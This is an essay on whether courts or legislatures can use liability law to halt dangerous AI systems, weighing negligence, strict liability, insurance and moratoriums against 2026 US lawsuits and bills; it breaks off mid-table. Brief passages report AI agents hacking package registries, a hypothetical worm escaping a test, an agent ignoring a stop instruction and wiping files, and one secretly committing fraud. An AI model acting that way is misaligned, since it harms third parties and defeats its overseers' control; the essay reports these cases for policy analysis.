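# Halting dangerous AI systems through liability law: when a moratorium is justified and how it compares with licensing and prohibition

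## What it means for liability law to halt an AI system

A liability-based moratorium on AI is a temporary halt to building or releasing a defined class of AI systems, ordered by a court or legislature because the danger to the public is grave and exceeds the public benefit. This would be an unusual use of liability law, which ordinarily lets a risky activity continue and makes whoever runs it pay for the harm. But courts and legislatures also have stronger tools. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to use one against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by barring it from developing new models without independent third-party guardrails and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

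### Negligence, strict liability and what a court can order

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order payment or other relief. Judges make most tort law case by case. In the United States each state has its own version, and a legislature can change it by statute.

For example, a company blasting rock in a quarry beside a village might send a stone through a neighbour's roof, and the neighbour might sue.

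Her ordinary claim is negligence. She has to show that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage for which she suffered a loss. The duty is rarely in doubt. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Whether the company took reasonable care is harder to settle. If the crew skipped the heavy mats that other quarries lay over a charge, she has a strong case, because courts treat a departure from an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But her claim fails if the crew did everything right and the stone flew anyway.

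Under strict liability she would win both times, because the company would have to pay for the roof however carefully it worked. Courts reserve one form of strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, including blasting, that care cannot make safe enough.

The usual remedy is damages, which here means paying for the roof. The other relevant remedy is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The judge might order the company to stop blasting, or to blast only under certain conditions. A temporary injunction would apply while the case is pending. A company that ignores the order is in contempt of court, and offering to pay for any further damage does not excuse it.

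The same law already covers AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that prompts its own model to write a computer worm to test the model's abilities. The worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The machines' owners could sue in negligence, and the dispute would be over whether the company took reasonable precautions in its testing. The outcome of such a suit was hard to predict when they wrote in May 2024, because they found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

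That argument does not require anyone to ask whether the model in the worm case was worth building. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) makes this point with the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, checking whether they used well-established safety practices without asking whether anyone should have developed such a system given the present state of safety knowledge. If he is right, ordinary negligence law hardly addresses the question on which a moratorium depends.

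### Paying afterwards and asking first

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gives the clearest account of the step from damages to a halt. They argue that in any conflict the state first decides who has the better claim, which they call the entitlement, and then decides how strongly to protect that claim.

Suppose the villagers are entitled to live free of flying rock. Under a liability rule, the quarry may still blast if it pays a price set by a court. Under a property rule, it may not blast unless the villagers agree, and they can name their own price or refuse. Courts usually enforce a liability rule with damages and a property rule with an injunction. A moratorium moves an activity from a liability rule to a property rule. A developer that could previously build a system and answer for any harm later needs someone's permission to build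 it while the moratorium lasts.

Calabresi and Melamed also explain why judges so often award only damages. A court usually does not know whether the blasting is worth more to the quarry than quiet is to the village. If the quarry must pay for all the harm, it will stay open only if it can still make money, which would show that the blasting is worth more. An injunction stops the blasting without this test, so it makes sense only when the court is already fairly sure which is worth more.

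A mistaken halt is also hard to undo when it protects many people. If a court wrongly stops a quarry to protect one neighbour, the quarry's owner can buy her consent to reopen. Calabresi and Melamed consider a polluter with 10,000 injured neighbours. Buying out all of them would probably cost too much, since each has a reason to hold out for more, so the injunction stands even where the activity is worth more than the harm. An AI developer whose systems endanger the public at large would need the consent of millions, so a public body has to be able to consent on their behalf. This is the best reason to insist that a moratorium have an exit condition, a finding or event that ends it, because that provides a way to correct a mistaken halt when bargaining can't.

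A halt by statute goes further than a property rule. If the legislature suspends blasting, no villager can sell the quarry permission to blast. Calabresi and Melamed call such an entitlement inalienable, and their reasons for creating one apply fairly well to AI. The injured may be so numerous that no polluter would ever pay the full price, so calculating it would be wasted effort. Or the harm may have no acceptable objective measure. They also mention the fear that a later generation will inherit a hazard it cannot reverse.

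Their framework is sometimes reduced to a rule of thumb, stated in Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a commentary on the article: injunctions suit cases where harm is hard to value in advance and bargaining is easy, and damages suit cases where harm is easier to value and bargaining is difficult. A catastrophe from an AI system would be hard to value and impossible to bargain over, so it fits neither half of the rule. This is some reason to think that the serious candidates for a moratorium should be treated like inalienable entitlements and therefore left to legislatures.

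Calabresi and Melamed argue that if the law only charged a thief the value of what he stole, every property rule would become a liability rule, since anyone willing to pay could take another person's property. Similarly, if the penalty for breaking a moratorium is a fine that a developer can comfortably afford, the moratorium sets a price for continuing rather than halting the developer.

### Three routes to a halt

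Liability law can bring an AI system to a stop in three ways, and they differ in who decides.

The developer may decide to halt the system because expected damages have made it unprofitable. In the quarry example, if each blast earns $10,000 and one in ten does $200,000 of damage even with every precaution, the expected harm is $20,000 a blast. Under negligence, a careful quarry owes nothing and keeps blasting. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $10,000 a blast, so it stops without being ordered to. If only one blast in a hundred did that damage, the expected damages would be $2,000 a blast and the quarry would rightly continue. Weil favours strict liability for AI because a company that bears the full social cost of its actions has reason to take every precaution that is worth its price.

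In symbols, a firm stops when

p × q × H > π

where p is the chance of harm, H the size of the harm, q the chance that the firm will actually have to pay for it, and π the firm's profit. If only one injured villager in four manages to sue and collect, the quarry's expected bill falls from $20,000 to $5,000 and the blasting resumes. The right-hand side has a flaw of its own. Profit is not public value, the benefit that an activity brings to people at large. A system might earn a great deal and do the public little good, or the reverse, and damages alone will not tell the two apart.

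A court can instead order a developer to stop, at the request of an injured person or a public authority such as a state attorney general. Such an order does not depend on the firm's own calculations, and it can come before the worst harm has happened. But it binds only the parties to the case, so the developer's rivals could carry on.

The legislature may instead halt a whole class of systems by statute for reasons taken from tort law, for example that care cannot make the activity safe enough or that no firm could pay for the harm. Leadership Now Project, an American business leaders' group, has asked for something similar. In its roadmap, the group calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models and also for AI liability rules, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

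Only the statute readily produces a full moratorium, which halts a defined class of systems until a set date or until a condition is met. A firm that withdraws a product to avoid lawsuits can bring it back whenever it decides the risk is worth taking. A temporary injunction ends when the litigation requires it, which may have little to do with whether the danger has passed. A moratorium's built-in end also distinguishes it from a prohibition, which has none, and from licensing, under which nobody may build or release a system until an authority approves it.

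### The doctrines that come closest

"Grave public danger without corresponding public value" is a fair description of the case for a halt. It is not a legal test, and a lawyer who simply proved it would not thereby win anything. The weighing has to go through some existing doctrine, and these come nearest:

| Doctrine | What the court weighs | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | How large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is, and its value to society | Strict liability for the harm |
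| Risk-utility test | The risks of a product's design against its benefits, usually with a safer design for comparison | Damages for a defective product |
| Category liability | Whether a type of product is too dangerous to sell at all, even if no safer version exists | Damages, in the few courts that accept the idea |
| Public nuisance | Whether an interference with a right common to the public is unreasonable | An order to stop, at a public authority's request |
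| Unfair trade practice (federal version) | Whether a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh | An order to stop, sometimes with penalties |

The doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities comes closest in wording to a test for halting an activity, since a court applying it openly considers both danger and social value. Yet when a plaintiff wins under it, the defendant faces a stricter duty to pay, and the activity, such as blasting, continues. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) could conceivably qualify, but that courts are quite hesitant to add activities to the list. Public nuisance and unfair practices are the doctrines that lead most directly to an order to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*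 reports that Florida's suit includes claims under both, alongside negligence and design defect.

A legislature has more freedom than a court. It can pass a statute that makes a halt depend on weighing a system's danger against its value, without having to extend existing doctrine.

### The other moratorium

In American AI policy, "moratorium" also refers to a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws. That freeze would stop states from regulating developers, whereas a moratorium on AI systems stops developers from building or releasing something. When Weil attacked a ten-year "moratorium" in June 2025, he was defending liability law against the federal freeze.

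The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove that proposal from a large budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House kept trying to curb state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to preempt (override) those it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

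The freeze returned in a shorter form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from legislating for three years on how developers build AI models but let them regulate how people use the models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). General state consumer protection laws would also survive (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since moved away from a broad override. In November she proposed that the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, preserve any state law more protective than its own rules. At the start of December, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, and a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate were still arguing over how much state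 law a federal one should displace (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The two moratoriums can still conflict. A state statute that suspended the building of a class of models would regulate exactly what the June draft would bar states from regulating. A suit under a general consumer protection statute would be more likely to survive the draft's restrictions.

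### The questions in order

A legislator, attorney general or judge considering a halt has a series of questions to answer. Their order matters because a clear answer to an early question can end the inquiry.

1. Would damages be enough? If the developer can pay for the harm and expects to have to, a halt adds little.
2. Does the danger outweigh the public value of the system, leaving its maker's profit aside?
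3. Does the trouble lie in one company's conduct or one faulty design, or in the whole class of systems? Only a fault in the whole class justifies stopping everyone.
4. Who should order the halt, a court or a legislature, and on what evidence?
5. Which systems does it cover, and what finding or event ends it?
6. Do the constitution and federal law allow it?
7. When liability stopped other products, did the public end up safer, and what did it lose?
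8. Would licensing or a prohibition do the job better?

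## When making developers pay for harm is not enough

Like the quarry under strict liability, a developer that had to pay for all the harm its systems cause would drop the ones that weren't worth their cost, without being ordered to. Anyone who wants a halt should therefore first explain why the threat of damages would fail.

### How liability stops an activity without an order

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, separates two decisions that a firm makes about a risky activity: how much care to take each time, and how often to do it. Let x be the firm's spending on care each time, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident does. Let z be the number of times the firm does the activity and b(z) its gain from doing so. If nobody else benefits, society does best when the firm picks x and z to maximise

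b(z) − z × (x + p(x) × h)

Under strict liability, that formula is also the firm's profit, so the firm's most profitable choice is also the best for society. Under negligence, a careful firm's profit is b(z) − zx, which leaves out harm, so the firm does the activity too often.

Suppose a developer could release five AI systems, earning $10m, $8m, $6m, $4m and $2m. Proper care costs $1m per system, and even with that care each system causes $4m of expected harm. Under strict liability, each release costs the developer $5m, so it releases only the first three. Under negligence, a developer that takes proper care doesn't pay for the harm, so each release costs it $1m and it releases all five, although the last two cost society more than they earn.

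Courts also have less to determine under strict liability, because they need only measure the harm. Shavell points out that under negligence, a court has to work out how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took, and some kinds of care leave no evidence. His example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how attentively its staff read test results.

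When victims can also reduce the risk, strict liability weakens their incentive to do so. A hospital that could count on full compensation would have less reason to patch its software. The usual solution is to deny compensation to careless victims.

### Harm beyond the developer's assets

All of this assumes that the firm actually pays. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; journal version 1984) asks when a society should regulate safety directly instead of relying on liability. The answer depends on whether firms could pay in full for the harm they do, whether they might avoid being sued, whether they or the public authority know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical tort, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

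Liability is limited by the developer's ability to pay. In an invented example, a new AI system would earn its developer $2bn and bring the public a further $1bn of benefit, but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1tn of harm. The developer has $50bn of assets.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the system | $3bn | $2bn |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1tn | $50bn |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $10bn | $0.5bn |
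| Expected result | $7bn loss | $1.5bn gain |
| Break-even chance of catastrophe | 0.3% | 4% |

The developer goes ahead because bankruptcy limits its loss to $50bn. If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.3% and 4%, the project makes society worse off, but having to pay damages does not deter the developer.

Some boards would refuse to risk bankruptcy for $2bn, however good the odds. But the owners in this example would give up the project only if they regarded losing the company as more than four times as bad as losing $50bn.

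Even a developer with unlimited assets would not choose perfectly. It would halt the system once the chance of catastrophe reached 0.2%, because it counts its own $2bn gain and ignores the public's $1bn. It would therefore abandon a system with a 0.25% chance of catastrophe, even though that system is worth having. This error is much smaller than the one that limited assets cause.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 killed eleven workers and cost tens of billions of dollars. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) argue that the financial consequences would have been far worse if the company responsible had been a medium-sized or even a large firm rather than a giant like BP, because much of the damage would have gone unpaid.

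Economists call a firm in that position judgment-proof, and the problem is worse for smaller firms. A developer with $5bn of assets would release the system in the example if the chance of catastrophe were below 40%. Liability therefore favors the company least able to pay. It also gives a rich company a reason to put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Before the 1980s, some firms existed only to run toxic waste sites, owned little but the land, and dissolved before anyone detected the leaks.

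### Harm that nobody can sue for

A developer that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may also never be held liable for it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, Weil, however, expects many AI harms to be easier to trace than the damage from greenhouse gases, because specific companies train and release each system.

The events of 2026 only partly support him. In May an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared code, to pause new signups. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later tied the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that case OpenAI itself identified its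 agents as responsible, according to an account Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*. Victims who must rely on clues in package names, or on the developer's admission, will sometimes have nobody to sue.

A victim who identifies the developer may still be unable to recover damages. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a person with at least $5,000 of losses sue over hacking, but generally only if the hacking was intentional or knowing. Dickinson Wright notes that this is hard to show against a company that had no idea what its agent was doing. Negligence doesn't require intent, but the victim must still show what precaution the company should have taken. One large AI provider's contracts now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract shouldn't bind an outsider whose computers the agent damages, but it could leave the final cost with a customer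 that has far fewer assets than the developer.

If the developer in the example has a 50% chance of not being sued, its expected liability falls to $0.25bn, and the chance of catastrophe at which it breaks even rises from 4% to 8%.

Even a wealthy developer would never have to pay for the very worst harms. Weil observes that nobody can sue after human extinction, or after AI systems have enslaved humanity. Such harms therefore add nothing to a developer's expected liability, however likely they are.

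### Who knows more about the danger

A better argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they usually know more than any official about what their models can do and what safeguards would cost. Weil emphasizes this advantage in arguing for liability, because a regulator who prescribes precautions has to identify the right ones in advance, while a company facing damages can find them for itself.

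But developers' knowledge has limits too. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, told senators in September 2026 that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A developer that estimates the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1% will act on its own estimate, and the threat of damages will not correct the mistake in time.

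Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when someone complains of an injury, whereas a safety agency has to inspect harmless firms too. That saving is small compared with a possible loss of $1tn.

If Shavell's conditions are met, there is a case for regulation, of which a moratorium is the most drastic kind. If compulsory testing cut the chance of catastrophe in the example from 1% to 0.1%, society would expect to gain $2bn from the system, less the cost of the tests. A moratorium would lose that gain. So the failure of damages is necessary to justify a moratorium, but not sufficient.

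### What compulsory insurance would change

A legislature could require insurance to address the problem that a developer may have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer may not release its system without $1tn of cover. An insurer that shared the 1% estimate would charge at least $10bn, so the developer would give up a project that earns $2bn. A much lower requirement would also stop the project, since at a 1% risk any cover above $200bn costs more than the profit. Cover of $50bn or less would change little, because it would only replace money that the developer already stood to lose.

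Insurance can also weaken deterrence. A developer loses less from an accident when its insurer pays, so it may take less care unless the insurer monitors it and charges more for carelessness. Shavell (2000) therefore considers forbidding liability insurance as well as requiring it.

Finding an insurer willing to sell $200bn of cover would be harder. Insurers do best when they have a long record of claims and when losses fall at different times, like house fires in different towns. Catastrophes from frontier AI have no such record, and a flaw in one widely used model could trigger every policy on it at once. An insurer that promised more than it owned would itself be judgment-proof. Weil accepts that the damage could be so large that "no plausible insurance policy could cover" it.

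Spreading liability among more companies helps somewhat. In a reply to a reader, Weil estimates that making other companies jointly liable with the developer would increase the most that victims could collect by less than a factor of ten. That might still be enough in the example, where the total has to pass only $200bn, if the other companies charged the developer for their share of the risk. An industry pool could have a similar effect. Keith reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear plant operators buy private insurance and share further costs after a serious accident, up to a cap. A similar cap for AI would leave any harm above it out of the developer's calculations.

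A law that requires insurance nobody will sell amounts to a moratorium that lasts until an insurer offers cover. Weil's insurance proposal would work roughly this way for the most advanced systems, since a company could train or release one only after finding a policy it could afford. Letting insurers decide when the moratorium ends may be sensible because, unlike most regulators, they have their own money at stake. But they care about the losses they would have to pay, so they have no more reason than the developer to worry about harm above the policy limit or about a catastrophe that leaves no courts to enforce a claim.

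A tax could charge developers for harm that liability would not make them pay for. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that the state should use liability as fully as it can and add a tax only to make up for suits that nobody would bring. The same reasoning applies when a developer cannot pay the full damages. In the example the developer could not pay $950bn of the $1tn, so the tax would be 1% of that, or $9.5bn. But the state has to estimate the expected harm to set such a tax, and the main attraction of liability is that it avoids that estimate. Officials confident enough to charge $9.5bn for a system they value at $3bn could stop it instead. The tax is still the better choice if they may have badly underestimated the system's value to its developer, because the developer could then pay and continue.

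### Weil's case for charging in advance

Weil makes the strongest case for making developers pay for the danger instead of halting their systems, because he accepts most of these failures and tries to fix them. He would apply strict liability to AI harms, either through the existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities or by statute. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, which would be forecast before training and measured before release.

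Weil's boldest proposal is to use punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation, to charge a company for a catastrophe that has not happened. One established reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone may deter too little, for instance because most victims will never sue. Under Weil's proposal, when an AI system causes a harm small enough for the company to pay for, and that harm reveals a risk too large for anyone to insure, the court would add the expected cost of the larger risk to the award.

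In the invented example, the developer expects to avoid paying for $9.5bn of the $10bn in expected harm. Suppose the system also has a 20% chance of a small accident with the same underlying cause, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop and wiping a company's files. If the court would award that company $47.5bn in punitive damages, the developer expects to pay 20% of that, or $9.5bn, before any catastrophe. Its expected bill is then the full $10bn, so it drops the project.

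The scheme depends on small accidents being fairly likely, and Weil concedes that it would not work very well where the people in charge expect few such "warning shots". Suppose the chance of the small accident is only 2%. The award would have to be $475bn, but the developer has only $50bn, so it expects to lose at most $1bn from the small accident and another $0.5bn from the catastrophe, and it goes ahead. With these figures, punitive damages stop the project only if the chance of a small accident is above 3%.

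A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that get it sued without reducing the larger danger. Weil recognises this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one, so that the company gains most by fixing the cause they share. This is a good principle, but a court would need to know a lot about the system to apply it.

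All this would require large changes to existing law. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks courts have the power to make both changes but that legislatures are more likely to do so. A statute would also give companies notice, whereas courts announce their rules one case at a time. If AI capabilities advanced very suddenly, the early cases might not finish in time to change anyone's behaviour.

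### Objections to wider liability

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, opposes leaving AI liability to the states. According to Weil, he argues that fragmented rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Frazier also thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while norms around AI are still forming, and he doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply it consistently.

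Weil replies that companies would not face a patchwork of state requirements, because the basic elements of negligence are similar in every state and strict liability sets no specific requirements. Companies would have the same incentive everywhere to make their systems safe enough to justify the damages they might owe. He is open to a single federal liability rule but objects to removing state rules before one exists. He also thinks that if AI is as promising as he and Frazier believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they cause.

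That last reply is sound in principle, though too much liability can drive useful products off the market. Frazier's concern for small developers is harder to answer. Liability alone burdens them little because they have little to lose, but compulsory insurance would remove this advantage and force some of them to close. Those closures are worth accepting if small developers' systems could cause the same catastrophe as a large company's. If not, they should be exempt from the insurance requirement.

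A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would make AI developers strictly liable for a narrow set of harms. A developer would be liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen that conduct. For example, a user might tell an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent might secretly steal strangers' identities through fraudulent emails. The user could not reasonably have foreseen the theft, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer neglected. The bill would help in such cases, but it would not make a developer any more able to pay for a catastrophe.

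Weil's most general argument is that liability works despite disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Regulators need some agreement before they can act, whereas damages rise with the injuries that occur. This is persuasive for harms common enough to produce many cases. For rare catastrophes, his remedy loses this advantage, because a judge or jury awarding $47.5bn for lost files has to estimate the chance and size of a disaster nobody has seen, which is much the same estimate a legislature would need for a moratorium.

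### The Senate's liability bills

Support for making AI companies pay grew after the Hugging Face attack. On September 30, 2026, several senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). They spoke at a hearing of a homeland security subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who had announced a liability bill the day before. His principle was "if you break it, you pay for it" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

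Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the subcommittee that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil claims. He warned that some criminal laws might fail because they require proof of intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel talked instead about keeping up with China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

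On October 1 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

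This is much closer to negligence than to the strict liability that Ohm recommended, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, however dangerous its agent. The criminal penalties may matter more. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies could face prison, a threat that works even if their companies could never pay the damages. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators that commit or attempt hacking offences. These suits could halt an activity instead of charging for its harm, but only after a developer or operator has committed or attempted an offence.

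Other proposals overlapped with it. An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, which might include the state liability statutes that Weil favours. On October 7, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

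The Hawley-Murphy bill had not become law by November 9, when Dickinson Wright found no federal statute on liability for AI agents. On November 18, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the proposals that the Congress meeting in January is likely to take up. The list also included the CLAIM Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan that would also let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the present Congress does not pass. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress and have promised to make AI a priority, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. They will still need the signature of President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

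## Weighing public danger against public value

Even when damages would not deter a developer, a halt makes sense only if the danger is greater than what the public would lose from halting the system. American law has several tests that compare the two.

### From six factors to two

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements, summaries of the law that courts may follow or ignore. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

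1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
2. the likelihood that the harm will be great
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The first five factors weigh against a quarry that blasts beside a village. A flying stone can kill, mats over the charge don't catch every stone, few people use explosives, and a village is the wrong place for them. The quarry's best defense is the last factor, value to the community, if the village depends on the quarry for its income.

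Henson (2024) explains in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that most courts begin with the third factor rather than simply adding up all of them, because ordinary negligence law is enough if reasonable care can make an activity safe.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, has only two requirements for an activity to count as abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Section 20 no longer considers the activity's value to the community, although most courts still use the older list of factors, which does.

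This change helps injured plaintiffs but does little for people who want a halt. Under section 20, an AI developer can't escape strict liability by pointing to the diseases its model might cure. But a judge who ruled against the developer would have found only that its activity was very risky and unusual, which might also be true of a laboratory that keeps a deadly virus to make a vaccine. Under section 520, the judge would at least have had to consider the activity's value, and a legislature or another court could use that finding.

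Value still has some indirect influence through common usage, since people tend to take up what they find useful, but common usage is a poor measure of value. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers learn to build them. Such models would then be harder to call uncommon, so the claim would weaken as the danger grew. Henson would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon for AI, arguing that people who don't know that an algorithm is making decisions about them cannot have accepted its risks.

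### Why strict liability is not a halt

An activity can be abnormally dangerous and still be lawful. Under section 520, its operator may be "socially justified in proceeding with his activity", as long as he does so at his own expense rather than his neighbours'.

Strict liability is therefore mainly for dangerous activities that are worth having. The drafters suggested that when an activity's value does not justify its risk, "it may be negligence merely to carry it on", which is much closer to the argument for a halt than strict liability is.

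Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether courts would accept that argument. Both think negligence is the only kind of liability clearly available against AI developers today, as Weil writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. But Weil expects courts to ask only how carefully a developer built and released its model, as in his example of the SUV driver. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone. In a 1951 English case, a judge said that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, "it should not be played there at all".

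Ramakrishnan argues that society accepts ordinary driving, including the occasional pointless detour, but has no custom of accepting the release of dangerous AI systems. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

His cases show that a court can condemn the decision to release a model, but not that it will. The Restatement (Third) notes that judges may refuse to hear a claim that merely making a product is negligent. Even a plaintiff who wins such a claim normally gets damages rather than an order halting the release.

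### Strict liability for AI

Henson, then a visiting professor at the University of Missouri, applied the six factors to software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients would benefit most. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, partly because those patients had less access to care, so the software passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it chose.

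Henson concludes that using such a tool may be abnormally dangerous, since doctors can't see the error and even the manufacturer had not noticed it, but her evidence makes this doubtful. When researchers told the manufacturer, it confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients, and changing what the software predicted removed 84% of the bias. A court that began with the third factor would probably conclude that reasonable care could fix most of the fault. Henson replies that the remaining 16% could still affect millions of people and that fixing one bias may create another. Those risks might justify making the manufacturer pay, but they would hardly justify halting the software when a repair was available.

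Henson wants strict liability combined with two layers of compulsory insurance, modelled on the arrangements for nuclear plants, rather than a halt. She expects this combination to help the AI industry grow.

The attack on Hugging Face revived the idea of a different liability system. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, compares advanced models to dynamite and nuclear waste ("ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous). Developers say that their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are imperfect, so some risk remains however careful they are. Porcaro would let a victim collect full damages from either the company that hosts a model or whoever was using it. Courts would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

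He admits that his proposal is "not a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally used the doctrine for injuries and property damage, whereas hackers usually steal data or money. State legislatures could remove that obstacle by statute. But like Henson, he proposes a way to make companies pay, and he doesn't claim it would address existential risk.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm its system does while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. The answer helps most of them, but a few will use it to hurt themselves. A developer that had to pay for every injury would make the chatbot refuse far too often. If the developer had to pay only when giving the information was unreasonable, it would have more reason to let the chatbot answer.

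Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would make the developer richer but leave it with the same reason to refuse to answer the question about doses. To change that, the government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which he thinks is impractical.

This argument is good for everyday uses but weaker for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as designing new pathogens. A legislature could limit strict liability to those capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is very dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is somewhat dangerous too. A court would have to decide where the line falls by comparing each capability's risk with the reasons for releasing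 it, which it could do more openly in a negligence case.

He also argues that negligence works better when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5bn of assets chooses among three safety programmes to guard against a $200bn catastrophe. The last two columns follow from his figures:

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to developer under strict liability |
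|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
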